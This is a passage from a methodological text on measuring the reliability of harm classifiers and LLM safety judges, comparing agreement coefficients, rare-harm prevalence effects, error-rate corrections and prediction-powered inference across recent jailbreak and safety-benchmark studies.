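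Alpha falls when harmful outputs are rare because expected disagreement shrinks much faster than observed disagreement. As prevalence falls from 50% to 1%, observed disagreement drops by a third, from 0.075 to 0.0505, but expected disagreement drops by 87%, from 0.50 to 0.066. At 1% prevalence, the observed disagreement of about 5% is not much lower than the 6.6% expected by chance.

AC1 moves in the opposite direction because it treats the same quantity, 2*p*(1 − *p*), as the *agreement* expected by chance. When that quantity is close to zero, AC1 is almost equal to percent agreement.

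Writing each measure in terms of observed disagreement makes the difference clearer:

- F1 = 1 − *D*ₒ / (2*p*)
- Alpha = 1 − *D*ₒ / [2*p*(1 − *p*)]
- AC1 = 1 − *D*ₒ / [1 − 2*p*(1 − *p*)]
- Percent agreement = 1 − *D*ₒ

F1, the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity, measures agreement on the harmful label alone. When *p* is small, alpha is close to F1 and AC1 is close to percent agreement, so choosing between alpha and AC1 is much like choosing between F1 and percent agreement. At 1% prevalence, F1 is 0.26 and alpha is 0.24, while percent agreement is 0.950 and AC1 is 0.946.

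The formula also shows which errors lower alpha most. At 1% prevalence, raising sensitivity from 0.90 to 1.00 would raise alpha only from 0.24 to 0.26, but raising specificity from 0.95 to 0.99 would raise it to 0.62. At 50% prevalence, the sensitivity improvement helps more, giving an alpha of 0.95 compared with 0.89 for the specificity improvement. A low alpha on a rare harm therefore usually means the classifier raises too many false alarms, and it is little help in estimating how many harmful outputs the classifier misses.

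### The dispute over high agreement and low coefficients

In 1990, Feinstein and Cicchetti pointed out that kappa can be very low when raters agree on nearly everything but use one label much more than the other. Many statisticians have since treated this "kappa paradox" as a defect in kappa, and the same objection applies to alpha and Scott's pi.

*A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* (Wongpakaran et al., 2013) describes two interviewers who assessed the same ten patients for dependent personality disorder. One diagnosed it in a single patient and the other in none. They agreed on 90% of the patients, yet kappa was 0 and AC1 was 0.89. Wongpakaran and colleagues, who include Gwet, prefer AC1 partly because it stays close to percent agreement. But the interviewers never agreed that anyone had the disorder, so an AC1 of 0.89 is no evidence that they could recognise it.

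Gwet (2002) had made a fuller case for AC1 a decade earlier, in *Inter-Rater Reliability*. He accepts that a coefficient may depend on prevalence, but objects to how kappa and pi depend on it. He argues that if raters are better at recognising harmless items than harmful ones, their score should be higher when most items are harmless. If they are equally good at both, their score should be high when prevalence is very low or very high. AC1 behaves this way, while kappa and pi fall towards zero at both extremes.

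Gwet modeled two raters who each have a sensitivity and specificity of 0.90 and make errors independently. Their percent agreement is 0.82 at every prevalence. As prevalence falls from 50% to 1%, kappa drops from 0.64 to 0.07 and AC1 rises from 0.64 to 0.78.

Gwet finds kappa's behaviour difficult to explain, but his own example suggests a reason for it. If no item is harmful, each rater still flags 10% of the items, all by mistake. Because the errors are independent, one rater's flags give no information about the other's. Kappa correctly reflects this with a value of 0, while AC1 is 0.78.

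Quarfoot and Levine (2016), in *How Robust Are Multirater Interrater Reliability Indices to Changes in Frequency Distribution?*, argue on more practical grounds that a coefficient should give roughly the same result for the same level of agreement, whatever the mix of items. They simulated eight raters scoring 100 items on a nine-point scale, combining six distributions of scores with six patterns of agreement. For one pattern of strong agreement, alpha ranged from 0.43 to 0.94, depending only on the distribution. AC2, Gwet's version of AC1 for ordered scales, ranged from 0.87 to 0.92.

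The complaint is justified when readers compare studies. The classifier in the table has an alpha of 0.85 on one benchmark and 0.24 on another, so a higher published alpha does not show that a classifier is better unless prevalence was similar. However, a coefficient can be stable across distributions but insensitive to the errors that matter. Quarfoot and Levine also simulated raters whose scores were unrelated, and alpha was more consistently close to zero than AC2 was.

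Comparing three classifiers at 1% prevalence shows how serious this is for harm labels:

| Classifier | Percent agreement | Alpha | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity 0.90, specificity 0.95 | 0.950 | 0.24 | 0.95 |
| Sensitivity 0.45, specificity 0.95 | 0.945 | 0.11 | 0.94 |
| Always answers "harmless" | 0.990 | −0.01 | 0.99 |

Halving the classifier's sensitivity barely changes AC1, and AC1 is highest for the program that detects nothing. Prevalence-adjusted kappa ranks the three the same way because it only rescales percent agreement. Alpha ranks that program last, but an alpha of 0.24 is a poor summary of a classifier that catches 90% of harmful outputs.

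Another objection is that AC1 measures something different from kappa rather than repairing it. Menzner and Leidner (2026), in *Multi-Label Agreement*, attribute this argument to Vach and Gerke and make a similar one themselves, that AC1 can be positive even when raters label independently. If two raters each flag a random 5% of the outputs, pi is 0 but AC1 is 0.90.

*High Agreement and High Prevalence* points out that AC1's expected agreement can never exceed 0.5, even if some raters label completely at random. A value of zero therefore means "no better than unrelated labels" on pi but not on AC1. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* adds that the verbal grades often used for kappa values, such as "substantial" or "almost perfect", do not apply to AC1. In the example, an AC1 of 0.90 would count as almost perfect on that scale, even though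 the two raters' labels are unrelated.

Krippendorff defends alpha by arguing that data with little variation contain little information about reliability, and has proposed checking whether the data are informative enough before relying on a coefficient. On this view, a low alpha from a sample with hardly any harmful outputs does not show that the raters are unreliable, because the sample barely tested whether they can tell harmful outputs from harmless ones.

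When harmful outputs are rare, alpha in a small sample can depend heavily on a single classification. Suppose that one of 100 outputs is harmful and that the classifier wrongly flags five others. Alpha is 0.26 if the classifier catches the harmful output and −0.03 if it misses it. At 1% prevalence, a random sample of 100 also has a 37% chance of containing no harmful outputs.

But the argument does not explain low values in large samples. Feng and Zhao (2016), in *Do Not Force Agreement*, object that alpha can be low when agreement is high, even if the data pass Krippendorff's own test of adequacy. The prevalence table supports them. A million outputs, 10,000 of them harmful, would provide plenty of information about the classifier, but alpha would still be 0.24. It would be low because the classifier's false alarms outnumber the harmful outputs it catches.

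### Testing the coefficients against a known answer

Other critics reject how these coefficients define chance. In *Assumptions behind Intercoder Reliability Indices*, Zhao, Liu and Deng (2012) analysed 22 measures and described 13 paradoxes that follow from the measures' assumptions. Zhao and other colleagues later tested seven of the measures in an experiment with known right answers.

Zhao, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Interrater reliability estimators tested against true interrater reliabilities*, explain the objection with an imaginary procedure. Before labelling an item, two raters each draw a marble. If the colours match, they label the item at random; otherwise, they label it honestly. They argue that alpha, kappa and pi assume raters behave like this. When nearly all the marbles are one colour, the draws nearly always match, so the raters would almost always guess. Real raters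 guess when an item is difficult, and they do not guess more just because one label is common.

For the experiment, more than 300 people compared the lengths of bars on a screen. The researchers had programmed the lengths, so they knew every correct answer. They matched the responses into 9,950 pairs and resampled these to build 384 sessions, each with two raters and 100 items. The sessions varied in three ways:

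- The number of answer options was two, four, six or eight.
- The longest bar exceeded the second longest by one to eight pixels, which set the difficulty.
- The correct answers split 50:50, 75:25 or 99:1.

Zhao and colleagues designed the bars so that people would guess only between the two longest. Two people who both guess should therefore agree on the wrong bar as often as on the right one. They estimated chance agreement as twice the share of wrong agreements and subtracted it from percent agreement to get what they call true reliability.

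| Average over sessions | 50:50 split | 99:1 split |
|---|---|---|
| True reliability | 0.550 | 0.560 |
| Percent agreement | 0.688 | 0.690 |
| AC1 | 0.592 | 0.619 |
| Alpha | 0.374 | 0.045 |

The split had almost no effect on true reliability, but alpha fell almost to zero. Across all 384 sessions, percent agreement explained 84% of the variation in true reliability, AC1 explained 72% and alpha explained 31%. AC1 came closest to the true values, with an average error of 9 percentage points, compared with 13 for percent agreement and 32 for alpha.

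The experiment is good evidence against reading alpha's chance term as an estimate of guessing. Measured chance agreement was 0.138 in the evenly split sessions and 0.130 in the most skewed ones, while alpha's estimate rose from 0.498 to 0.676. However, a chance term can also serve as a baseline for how often the labels would match if someone shuffled them, even if nobody guessed. Menzner and Leidner similarly note that expected agreement always comes from a chosen model and never from direct observation.

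The result is much weaker as a guide to harm labelling because the experiment defines true reliability as all agreements minus twice the wrong agreements, which equals the right agreements minus the wrong ones. With two options, this is always the sum of the two raters' accuracies minus 1. It counts every item equally, so the common label dominates it, as it does percent agreement. Two programs that always answer "harmless" when 1% of outputs are harmful are each 99% accurate, so their true reliability is 0.98.

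The same formula shows that a true reliability of 0.56 can mean little when a harm is rare. It corresponds to an average accuracy of 78%. At 1% prevalence, a rater who correctly labelled 78% of harmful outputs and 78% of harmless ones would have a precision of about 3%. This does not matter in the bar task, where no answer is more important than another. But a safety benchmark is meant to find the rare answer, so an alpha near zero is a reasonable warning there.

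The tasks also produce different kinds of mistakes. Participants comparing bar lengths mostly erred by guessing between two similar bars, whereas a harm classifier may be wrong about every parody or every apology. The participants also could not know which answer would be common, while people who label benchmark outputs often have a good idea of how much harm to expect. Zhao and colleagues say that visual judgements do not represent all tasks, and they leave the reliability of machine raters to later studies.

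In a follow-up, *Liberal-Conservative Hierarchies of Intercoder Reliability Estimators*, Zhao, Feng and colleagues (2024) argue that the experiment's results should have invalidated alpha, kappa and pi. They also say these coefficients have an "evenness bias", because a fixed pass mark is easier to reach when the data are evenly divided. The second criticism also applies to harm labels, since the classifier in the prevalence table would pass a requirement of 0.80 at 50% prevalence and fail it at 5%. They advise reporting at least two measures that suit the situation. For a rare harm, percent agreement and AC1 would be a poor pair because their values are almost the same.

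### Skewed verdicts in two recent studies

A study from Canada's National Research Council and Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority shows these problems in current LLMs. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) tested whether six classifiers give the same verdict after a response is translated or reworded. GPT-4o-mini wrote 300 responses to requests for regulated advice or automated decisions, such as credit scoring, and 56 responses to requests involving violence, crime and similar subjects. The researchers machine-translated all of them from English into five other languages. For the advice set, GPT-4o-mini also wrote ten paraphrases of each response.

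Each classifier answered six yes-or-no questions, including whether the response was safe and whether it was a refusal. These are some of the results for the advice set across the six languages:

| Classifier | Question | Percent agreement | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command-A | Safe? | 98.67% | 0.09 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Safe? | 80.04% | 0.58 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Safe? | 100% | undefined |
| Command-A | Refusal? | 99.89% | 0.00 |
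| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Refusal? | 99.88% | 0.86 |

Command-A looks more consistent than Claude Haiku 4.5 by percent agreement but much less consistent by alpha. Command-A's percent agreement and alpha on safety imply that it used its rarer verdict only about 13 times in 1,800 labels, and hardly ever for two versions of the same response. Haiku changed its verdict more often, but it used both labels often enough for its verdicts to show a pattern.

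On refusals, Command-A and Gemini have almost the same percent agreement, but their alphas are 0.00 and 0.86. A single "refusal" label among 1,800 would produce Command-A's figures, because alpha is exactly 0 when only one label differs from all the others. Gemini's figures would fit a case where it called one response a refusal in all six languages and gave one stray label to another response. If so, consistent recognition of one refusal explains nearly all of the difference in alpha. Alpha correctly gives weight to that success, but one response is too little evidence to call Gemini reliable and Command-A unreliable.

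GPT-4o-mini gave every response the same safety verdict in every language, so expected disagreement is zero. Alpha is undefined here because its formula divides by expected disagreement. GPT-4o-mini also generated the responses it judged, which is another reason not to take its perfect consistency as evidence of accuracy.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues make a slightly too strong claim when they conclude that high percent agreement with low alpha reflects a dominant label rather than real reliability. They had no human labels, so they could not tell whether their classifier correctly found nearly all the advice safe or could not recognise unsafe advice. Either kind of classifier would produce high agreement and a low or undefined alpha. Their recommendation to report percent agreement with a chance-corrected coefficient is sound, but following it would not show which kind they had.

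The paraphrases gave similar results. Command-A had an alpha of 0.08 on safety at 98.37% agreement, and Gemma 3 27B had 0.63 at 98.17%. Some paraphrases made the endorsement in a response stronger or weaker, though, so not every changed verdict was necessarily a mistake. A more confident recommendation on credit or hiring, for example, might reasonably get a different safety verdict.

Low alphas in the study came from real disagreement about what counts as unsafe as well as from skew. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues compared the six classifiers with one another on the English advice set, agreement on safety was 73.77% but alpha was −0.04. Haiku had labelled most of the responses unsafe on the grounds that an LLM should not give such advice, while the others had mostly labelled them safe. Percent agreement alone would make this disagreement look moderate.

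Verdicts can also be skewed towards failure. In *AdversaBench*, Khandelwal (2026) had three LLMs judge whether a small model had failed at reasoning, following instructions or using tools. The same statistics apply to these verdicts as to harm labels. Failures made up 90% to 97% of each judge's verdicts. Pairs of judges agreed on 80% to 87% of outputs, but kappa ranged from −0.05 to −0.11.

Khandelwal treats the low kappas mainly as a sign of skew and prefers to report how often the judges disagreed in each category. The published figures fit 30 outputs, not the 45 the paper gives, with one, three and three "pass" verdicts from the three judges. The percent agreement would be higher than reported if any two judges had passed the same output, so all seven passes fell on different outputs. The low kappas therefore correctly reflect that the judges showed no agreement on what counts as a pass.

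That is still not strong evidence that the judges are bad. Two judges who each passed three of 30 outputs at random would share only 0.3 passes on average, so finding none is unsurprising. The study also kept attacking the model until the judges, or a fourth LLM that settled split votes, confirmed a failure, so an output that two judges had passed was probably less likely to be confirmed and enter the data. For the two judges with three passes each, AC1 would be 0.76, which would hide both the lack of shared passes and these possible explanations for it.

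### What to report for a rare harm

Researchers should publish the full table of counts, because readers can calculate every measure in this section from it. They should also report prevalence, sensitivity, specificity and precision, along with alpha as a measure of reproducibility. If they add AC1 or percent agreement, they should also give the score of a program that always answers "harmless" on the same sample. Menzner and Leidner recommend choosing the main coefficient in advance, which prevents researchers from picking the most flattering one afterwards.

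The sample also needs enough harmful outputs. Suppose prevalence is 1% and researchers can label 1,000 outputs. A random sample would contain about ten harmful ones. If the classifier caught nine of them, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity would run from roughly 60% to 98%. If the sample instead had 200 harmful and 800 harmless outputs, and the classifier caught 180 of the harmful ones, the interval would narrow to between 85% and 93%. The estimate of specificity would be almost as precise with 800 harmless outputs as with 990.

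Enriching the sample raises alpha and precision. With 20% of the outputs harmful, the same classifier would have an alpha of 0.82 and a precision of 82%, compared with 0.24 and 15% at the benchmark's prevalence. Researchers should state that such figures come from the enriched sample, and record how they selected the outputs so that they can reweight the results.

Researchers could find the extra harmful outputs through user reports, a different screening method or attacks known to succeed, and then have people label the candidates. They should not draw only on outputs that the classifier flagged, because that sample would leave out the harmful outputs it missed. These outputs should be of the kinds that the benchmark is meant to count, since a classifier's sensitivity can differ between kinds of harm.

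If the reference labels mark no outputs in the final sample as harmful, sensitivity is undefined, and no agreement coefficient can show how well the classifier detects harmful outputs. If the classifier also flags nothing, alpha is undefined too, and reporting it as 1 would make the classifier look perfect when it has not been tested on harmful outputs. From such a sample, researchers can report only the specificity and the number of harmless outputs used to calculate it.

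## Applying a validation result to new outputs

Researchers usually check a harm classifier against human raters once, then use it for months on new models, attacks and categories of harm. The alpha from that check describes the classifier only on the outputs that people labelled. On new outputs, alpha can change because the prevalence of harm differs, the classifier's error rates differ, or both. Researchers can recalculate alpha from the old error rates and the new prevalence if only prevalence has changed, but they need new human labels if the error rates have changed.

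### Telling the two changes apart

Take the classifier from the previous section, whose alpha was 0.85 when half the outputs were harmful, and suppose its alpha on a new set is 0.42. At least two explanations fit:

| | Prevalence | Sensitivity | Specificity | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation set | 50% | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| New set, same error rates | 2.3% | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.42 |
| New set, more false alarms | 5% | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.42 |

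If the classifier's error rates are unchanged, it works as well as before, but if its specificity has fallen from 0.95 to 0.90, it wrongly flags twice the share of harmless outputs. Researchers cannot tell these cases apart from alpha alone, so they should compare sensitivity and specificity between the validation set and the new outputs before comparing alphas.

Even these two rates are averages over easier and harder outputs. Suppose a classifier catches 95% of harmful weapons instructions but only 60% of harmful propaganda. If 80% of the harmful outputs are weapons instructions and the rest are propaganda, its overall sensitivity is 88%. If those shares are reversed, its sensitivity falls to 67%, although the classifier detects each kind as well as before. Researchers who have estimated the rates for each kind can adjust for a new mix without labelling more outputs.

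### Reweighting an enriched sample

The same method works for a sample to which researchers have deliberately added harmful outputs:

1. Divide the benchmark's outputs into groups (strata) whose shares are known, for example by harm category, tested model or the classifier's own verdict.
2. Have people label a random sample from each stratum.
3. For each stratum, calculate the shares of correct flags, false alarms, misses and correct passes.
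4. Multiply these shares by the stratum's share of the benchmark, add them up across strata, and calculate alpha and the other measures from the resulting table.

Every harmful rate in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) comes from GPT-4o-mini. To validate its labels, the researchers drew 100 outputs it had labelled unsafe and 100 it had labelled safe. The human labels differed from 1 of the unsafe labels and 13 of the safe labels, which gives 93% agreement, an alpha of 0.86 and an apparent sensitivity of 88%. The paper concludes that its harmful rates are mild underestimates.

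That conclusion depends on how often the classifier flags outputs in the full benchmark. Suppose it flags 10% of them. For every 1,000 outputs, the reweighted table is:

| | Human label: harmful | Human label: harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier label: harmful | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Classifier label: harmless | 117 | 783 | 900 |
| Total | 216 | 784 | 1,000 |

Alpha is now 0.56 and sensitivity is 46%. The true harmful rate is about 22%, more than double the 10% the classifier reports. The 13 misses out of 100 have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 8% to 21%, which puts the true rate between about 17% and 29%. The underestimate would be mild only if the classifier flagged a large share of outputs. If it flagged 50%, for example, the true rate would be about 56%.

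Sensitivity drops so far because the researchers sampled by the classifier's verdict. They can estimate precision directly from such a sample, but it overrepresents flagged outputs, so they need to reweight it to estimate sensitivity and specificity. If researchers instead sample separately from outputs already known to be harmful and harmless, they can estimate sensitivity and specificity directly but need to reweight for precision.

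*Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* (2026) applies reweighting to the harmful rate. One person labelled 250 outputs from four conditions. The sample included extra outputs close to the classifier's cut-off, where its labels are least certain. Kappa was 0.59 overall and ranged from 0.50 to 0.68 across conditions. These values appear to describe this deliberately difficult sample. If so, they probably understate agreement on the full set. After reweighting, replacing the classifier's labels with human ones raised the harmful rate by 7.2 percentage points in one condition and lowered it by 3.4 in another. The main rankings stayed the same, but the gap between those two conditions changed by more than 10 points.

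### Correcting the harmful rate

Researchers can also correct the harmful rate directly if they know the classifier's error rates. The observed rate combines correct flags and false alarms, as in the formula given earlier for the share of outputs that a classifier labels harmful. Solving that formula for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

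Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for LLM judges. If a classifier with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 flags 12% of outputs, the corrected rate is

(0.12 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.07 / 0.85 = 8.2%

As a check, 1,000 outputs would include about 82 harmful ones, of which the classifier catches 74. It also wrongly flags 46 of the 918 harmless ones, so it flags 120 outputs in total.

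For this classifier, misses and false alarms are equal in number when a third of the outputs are harmful. The raw rate is too high when the harmful share is below a third and too low when it is above.

Errors also distort comparisons between models, even if the classifier has the same error rates for every model. If it flags 12% of one model's outputs and 8% of another's, the corrected rates are 8.2% and 3.5%. The first model's flagged rate is 1.5 times the second's, but its corrected rate is 2.3 times as high. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* grades most systems by dividing their harmful rate by that of a reference system, and predicts that this will absorb part of the shared error. But division does not cancel false alarms, because they add nearly the same amount to both rates. Subtracting one rate from the other does cancel them, but the result is the true difference multiplied by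 sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 0.85 here.

### How uncertain error rates widen the interval

The correction treats sensitivity and specificity as known, but researchers estimate them from a limited number of human labels. Lee and colleagues give an approximate variance for the corrected rate that allows for this:

[*q*(1 − *q*)/*n* + (1 − *v*)² *t*(1 − *t*)/*m*₀ + *v*² *s*(1 − *s*)/*m*₁] / (*s* + *t* − 1)²

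*q* is the observed rate among *n* outputs, *v* is the corrected rate, *s* is sensitivity and *t* is specificity. People labelled *m*₀ outputs harmless and *m*₁ harmful.

Suppose the observed 12% comes from 1,000 outputs. If the error rates were known exactly, the 95% interval around 8.2% would be ±2.4 percentage points. If the error rates are estimated from 100 harmful and 100 harmless outputs, the interval is ±5.2 points, or about 3% to 13%. Running the classifier on more outputs, however many, would not narrow it below ±4.6 points.

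Most of the variance comes from specificity, since over 90% of the outputs are harmless and a small error in the false alarm rate affects all of them. Lee and colleagues therefore recommend dividing the labels unequally. For this example, their rule gives about 168 harmless and 32 harmful outputs, which narrows the interval to ±4.4 points. Studying missed harm requires extra harmful outputs instead, so researchers should choose the sample according to the estimate they most need.

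In simulations with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, Lee and colleagues' intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time. Intervals around the raw rate almost never contained it, except where false positives and false negatives nearly cancelled out.

When outputs come in clusters, such as many responses to the same request, the formula makes the interval too narrow. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of peer-review comments were similar, and resampled whole papers to account for clustering. In each of 10,000 rounds, the researchers drew a new set of papers and new values for sensitivity and specificity, then recalculated the corrected rate. A safety benchmark could resample whole harmful behaviours in the same way.

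### Prediction-powered inference

Researchers could also have people label a random sample of the new outputs and estimate the harmful rate from those labels alone. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines these labels with the classifier's labels on the remaining outputs. It starts with the classifier's harmful rate on the remaining outputs and subtracts the amount by which the classifier overestimates the rate in the human-labelled sample.

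For example, suppose the classifier flags 12% of 1,000 unlabelled outputs. In a random sample of 200 other outputs, it flags 23, while human raters judge 16 to be harmful. The classifier overcounts by 7 out of 200, or 3.5 percentage points, so the estimated share of harmful outputs is 12 − 3.5 = 8.5%. This method doesn't need separate estimates of sensitivity and specificity.

A refinement called PPI++ adds a weight, λ, that reflects how informative the classifier is:

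estimate = human rate in the sample + λ × (classifier's rate on the unlabelled outputs − classifier's rate in the sample)

Setting λ to 1 gives ordinary prediction-powered inference, and setting it to 0 ignores the classifier. In the example, the human rate is 8% and the classifier's two rates are 12% and 11.5%, so with λ = 0.5 the estimate is 8% + 0.5 × (12% − 11.5%) = 8.25%.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compare these methods mathematically. With their formulas, a true rate of 8.2% and the same classifier, 200 random human labels and 1,000 unlabelled outputs give these approximate 95% intervals:

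| Method | Half-width of the interval |
|---|---|
| Human labels only | 3.8 points |
| Sensitivity and specificity correction | 4.4 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 3.8 points |
| PPI++ with the best weight | 2.9 points |

In this example, the sensitivity and specificity correction is worse than ignoring the classifier. Similarly, when Lee and colleagues tested seven LLM judges on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two responses, none was accurate enough for the corrected estimate to beat the same number of human labels used alone. PPI++ does better here because it gives the classifier only about half the weight that ordinary prediction-powered inference does.

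These advantages disappear if the human labels come from a different mix of outputs. Suppose the classifier's error rates are unchanged but half of the labelled outputs are harmful. The classifier flags 47.5% of them, an undercount of 2.5 points. Ordinary prediction-powered inference would add those points to the observed 12% and report 14.5%, which is further from the true 8.2% than the raw rate is. The sensitivity and specificity correction would still give 8.2%. Lee and colleagues prefer it for this reason, while Chen and colleagues argue for prediction-powered inference on the assumption that the labels are a random sample of the outputs being measured, so their recommendations apply to different situations.

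*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) cites evidence that prediction-powered inference can do worse than ordinary methods when there are very few labels, and its software requires at least 15 labels. Fifteen is too few for a rare harm, because at a prevalence of 8.2%, a random sample of 15 outputs has more than a one in four chance of containing no harmful ones.

### When the old error rates no longer apply

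The sensitivity and specificity correction depends on the error rates being the same in both sets. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* shows how this can fail. The error rates given earlier for its classifiers, a sensitivity of 83.6% and a specificity of 62.1%, come from a human-labelled validation set. On the benchmark itself they flagged 18.65% of responses to jailbreak prompts, and the correction gives

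(0.1865 + 0.621 − 1) / (0.836 + 0.621 − 1) = −42%

A negative rate is impossible. With a specificity of 62.1%, the classifiers would flag about 38% of responses even if every one were harmless, so they must have raised false alarms far less often on the benchmark than on the validation set. The validation set's 859 responses came from 15 original requests and 12 tested models, while the benchmark used 264 requests and 8 models. The validation set may also have contained fewer plain refusals, which are easy to label. Whatever the reason, researchers cannot use the published error rates to correct the benchmark's rates of harmful responses.

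In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) tested whether the style of an output changes a classifier's verdict. They took 50 harmful and 50 harmless responses and had an LLM rewrite each in three styles while keeping the meaning. People then labelled the rewritten responses without seeing the original labels, and their labels matched the originals for 99% to 100% of responses. The prevalence of harm therefore hardly changed, so any substantial change in the results came from changes in the classifiers' error rates.

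One style had little effect on most of the four classifiers, a second slightly improved them all, and a third made three of them miss more harm. The third style affected the HarmBench classifier most, raising its miss rate from 12% to 36% (from 6 to 18 of the 50 harmful responses). ShieldGemma's miss rate rose by 20 points, and WildGuard's rose by 10 in the results table, although the text says 12. LLaMA Guard missed slightly less harm in this style but raised more false alarms. Each harmful response changes the miss rate by 2 points, so only the larger effects are informative.

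For the HarmBench classifier, alpha falls from 0.66 on the original responses to 0.50 on the rewritten ones. The share of responses it flags as harmful falls from 55% to 39%, while the true rate stays at about 50%. Correcting the 39% with the original sensitivity of 0.88 and specificity of 0.78 gives 26%, which is even further from the true rate. The correction fails because it assumes that sensitivity and specificity are unchanged, but the classifier misses more of the harmful responses after they are rewritten.

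*Safer or Luckier?* found the large preferences for apologetic wording described earlier by comparing nearly identical outputs. In comparisons between different models, adding the apology to one model's outputs changed its win rate by at most 15 points. The order of the two outputs changed the rate by up to 29 points, and making an output wordier changed it by at most 2. The 15-point figure is the better guide to comparisons between real models, and it is large enough to reverse a close one. These judges chose between outputs, so the figures do not translate directly into error rates for a classifier that labels one output at a time.

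The study also found that closer agreement with human raters did not reliably mean less sensitivity to wording. A validation set can hide this sensitivity. If 80% of its safe outputs contain an apology and few of its harmful ones do, a classifier that treats apologies as a sign of safety will agree well with human raters. Its alpha will fall sharply when the model being tested apologises and then gives a harmful answer anyway. A better validation set would also include harmful outputs with apologies and harmless ones without them.

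Error rates can also change because the meaning of "harmful" changes. *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini et al., 2026) gave 13 LLM judges safety policies that departed from common ones and found that the judges mostly kept applying their own standard of what is unsafe. A classifier that agreed with people under its developer's policy may therefore disagree with them under a benchmark's stricter or looser one. The paper also tested requests written to include slang or events from after July 2024, close to when many of the judges' training data ends. Explaining the new terms in these 194 requests raised F1 by an average of 0.06. An old validation result can therefore overstate how well a classifier handles newer language.

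### What *A Coin Flip for Safety* can and cannot establish

The most pessimistic evidence about new outputs comes from *A Coin Flip for Safety*, an ICML paper. The researchers sent 100 HarmBench requests to four models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters, using five attack methods, one of which was to make the request directly. People rated the responses from 1 to 5, and a rating of 3 or more counted as harmful.

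For the main comparison, the researchers balanced the data so that every combination of model and attack had equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, 2,746 in total. Guessing would be right half the time, and the four classifiers did little better on average. Accuracy also varied by combination. On direct requests, the HarmBench classifier was right about 45% of the time for Llama-3.1-8B and 58% of the time for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. Changing the cut-off would not have helped much, because the scores barely separated harmful responses from harmless ones.

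The same classifier did far better in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026), where it matched the majority human label on 90% of 596 responses. Its reported precision and 97% sensitivity imply a specificity of about 84%. At those rates, it should also be right about 91% of the time on a balanced set. Prevalence therefore cannot explain the drop to near chance, and the error rates must have differed between the two evaluations.

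Part of the difference probably arises because, as described earlier, people labelled only the responses that StrongREJECT had flagged. This removes nearly all the easy refusals and keeps harmless responses that look harmful enough to fool at least one classifier. A made-up example shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose 100 of 1,000 responses are harmful, and a first classifier flags 90 of them along with 90 harmless ones. A second classifier might then perform as follows:

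| Second classifier | On the 180 flagged responses | On all 1,000 responses |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses caught | 80 of 90 | 85 of 100 |
| Harmless responses correctly passed | 30 of 90 | 835 of 900 |
| Accuracy | 61% | 92% |
| Alpha | 0.16 | 0.63 |

If only the 180 flagged responses were labeled, this classifier would look almost useless, but its performance on the other 820 would be unknown. Similarly, the data from *A Coin Flip for Safety* cannot be used to calculate any classifier's sensitivity, specificity or alpha for all outputs. Reweighting cannot fix this, because one stratum has no human labels.

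The preprint also contains inconsistent figures. It reports 1,437 harmful responses as 78% of the data and 5,205 harmless ones as 22%, but those counts work out to 22% and 78%. The counts are more likely to be right, since the paper reports that responses became less common as the rating rose from 1 to 5. The two counts add up to 6,642, so the total of 6,442 in one passage also appears to be a mistake. If the counts are right, only about a fifth of the labelled responses that StrongREJECT had flagged were harmful.

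The finding still matters for research on attacks, because researchers count flagged responses as successes. Some attacks make many attempts at each request, up to 10,000 in this study, and count as successful if the classifier flags any of them. If a classifier wrongly flags just 0.1% of harmless responses, and its errors are independent, there is a 63% chance of at least one false success in 1,000 harmless responses. One attack can therefore appear stronger than another only because it gives the classifier more chances to make a mistake.

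*A Coin Flip for Safety* corrects for this by multiplying the success rate by the classifier's precision. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest after this correction. Multiplying by precision removes false alarms but does not add back the harmful outputs the classifier missed. In the earlier example, 74 of the 120 flagged outputs are harmful, so 12% × 74/120 gives 7.4%. Dividing by the sensitivity of 0.90 gives the full corrected rate of 8.2%. This last step was not possible in the study because nobody had labelled the unflagged responses.

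The researchers also propose a smaller benchmark of the 41 requests that classifiers judged most accurately. Average accuracy on these requests rises to 70%. Using only these requests may make comparisons more reliable, but it also changes what the benchmark covers. Subtle harms are probably among the hardest to judge, and a benchmark that leaves them out cannot measure how often models produce them.

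### Reusing error rates across tested models

It would save a lot of labelling to estimate sensitivity and specificity once and use them to correct the rates of every tested model. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that this can reverse a comparison. LLM judges graded two models' answers to exam questions with known answers, so the true accuracies were available. In biology, Gemma 3 12B was really 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. These are the estimates with Mistral Large as the judge:

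| Method | Estimated lead of Gemma over Qwen | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's raw labels | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Correction with shared error rates | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Correction with separate error rates | −0.2 points | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++ with separate human labels | +14.9 points | +5.9 to +23.7 |

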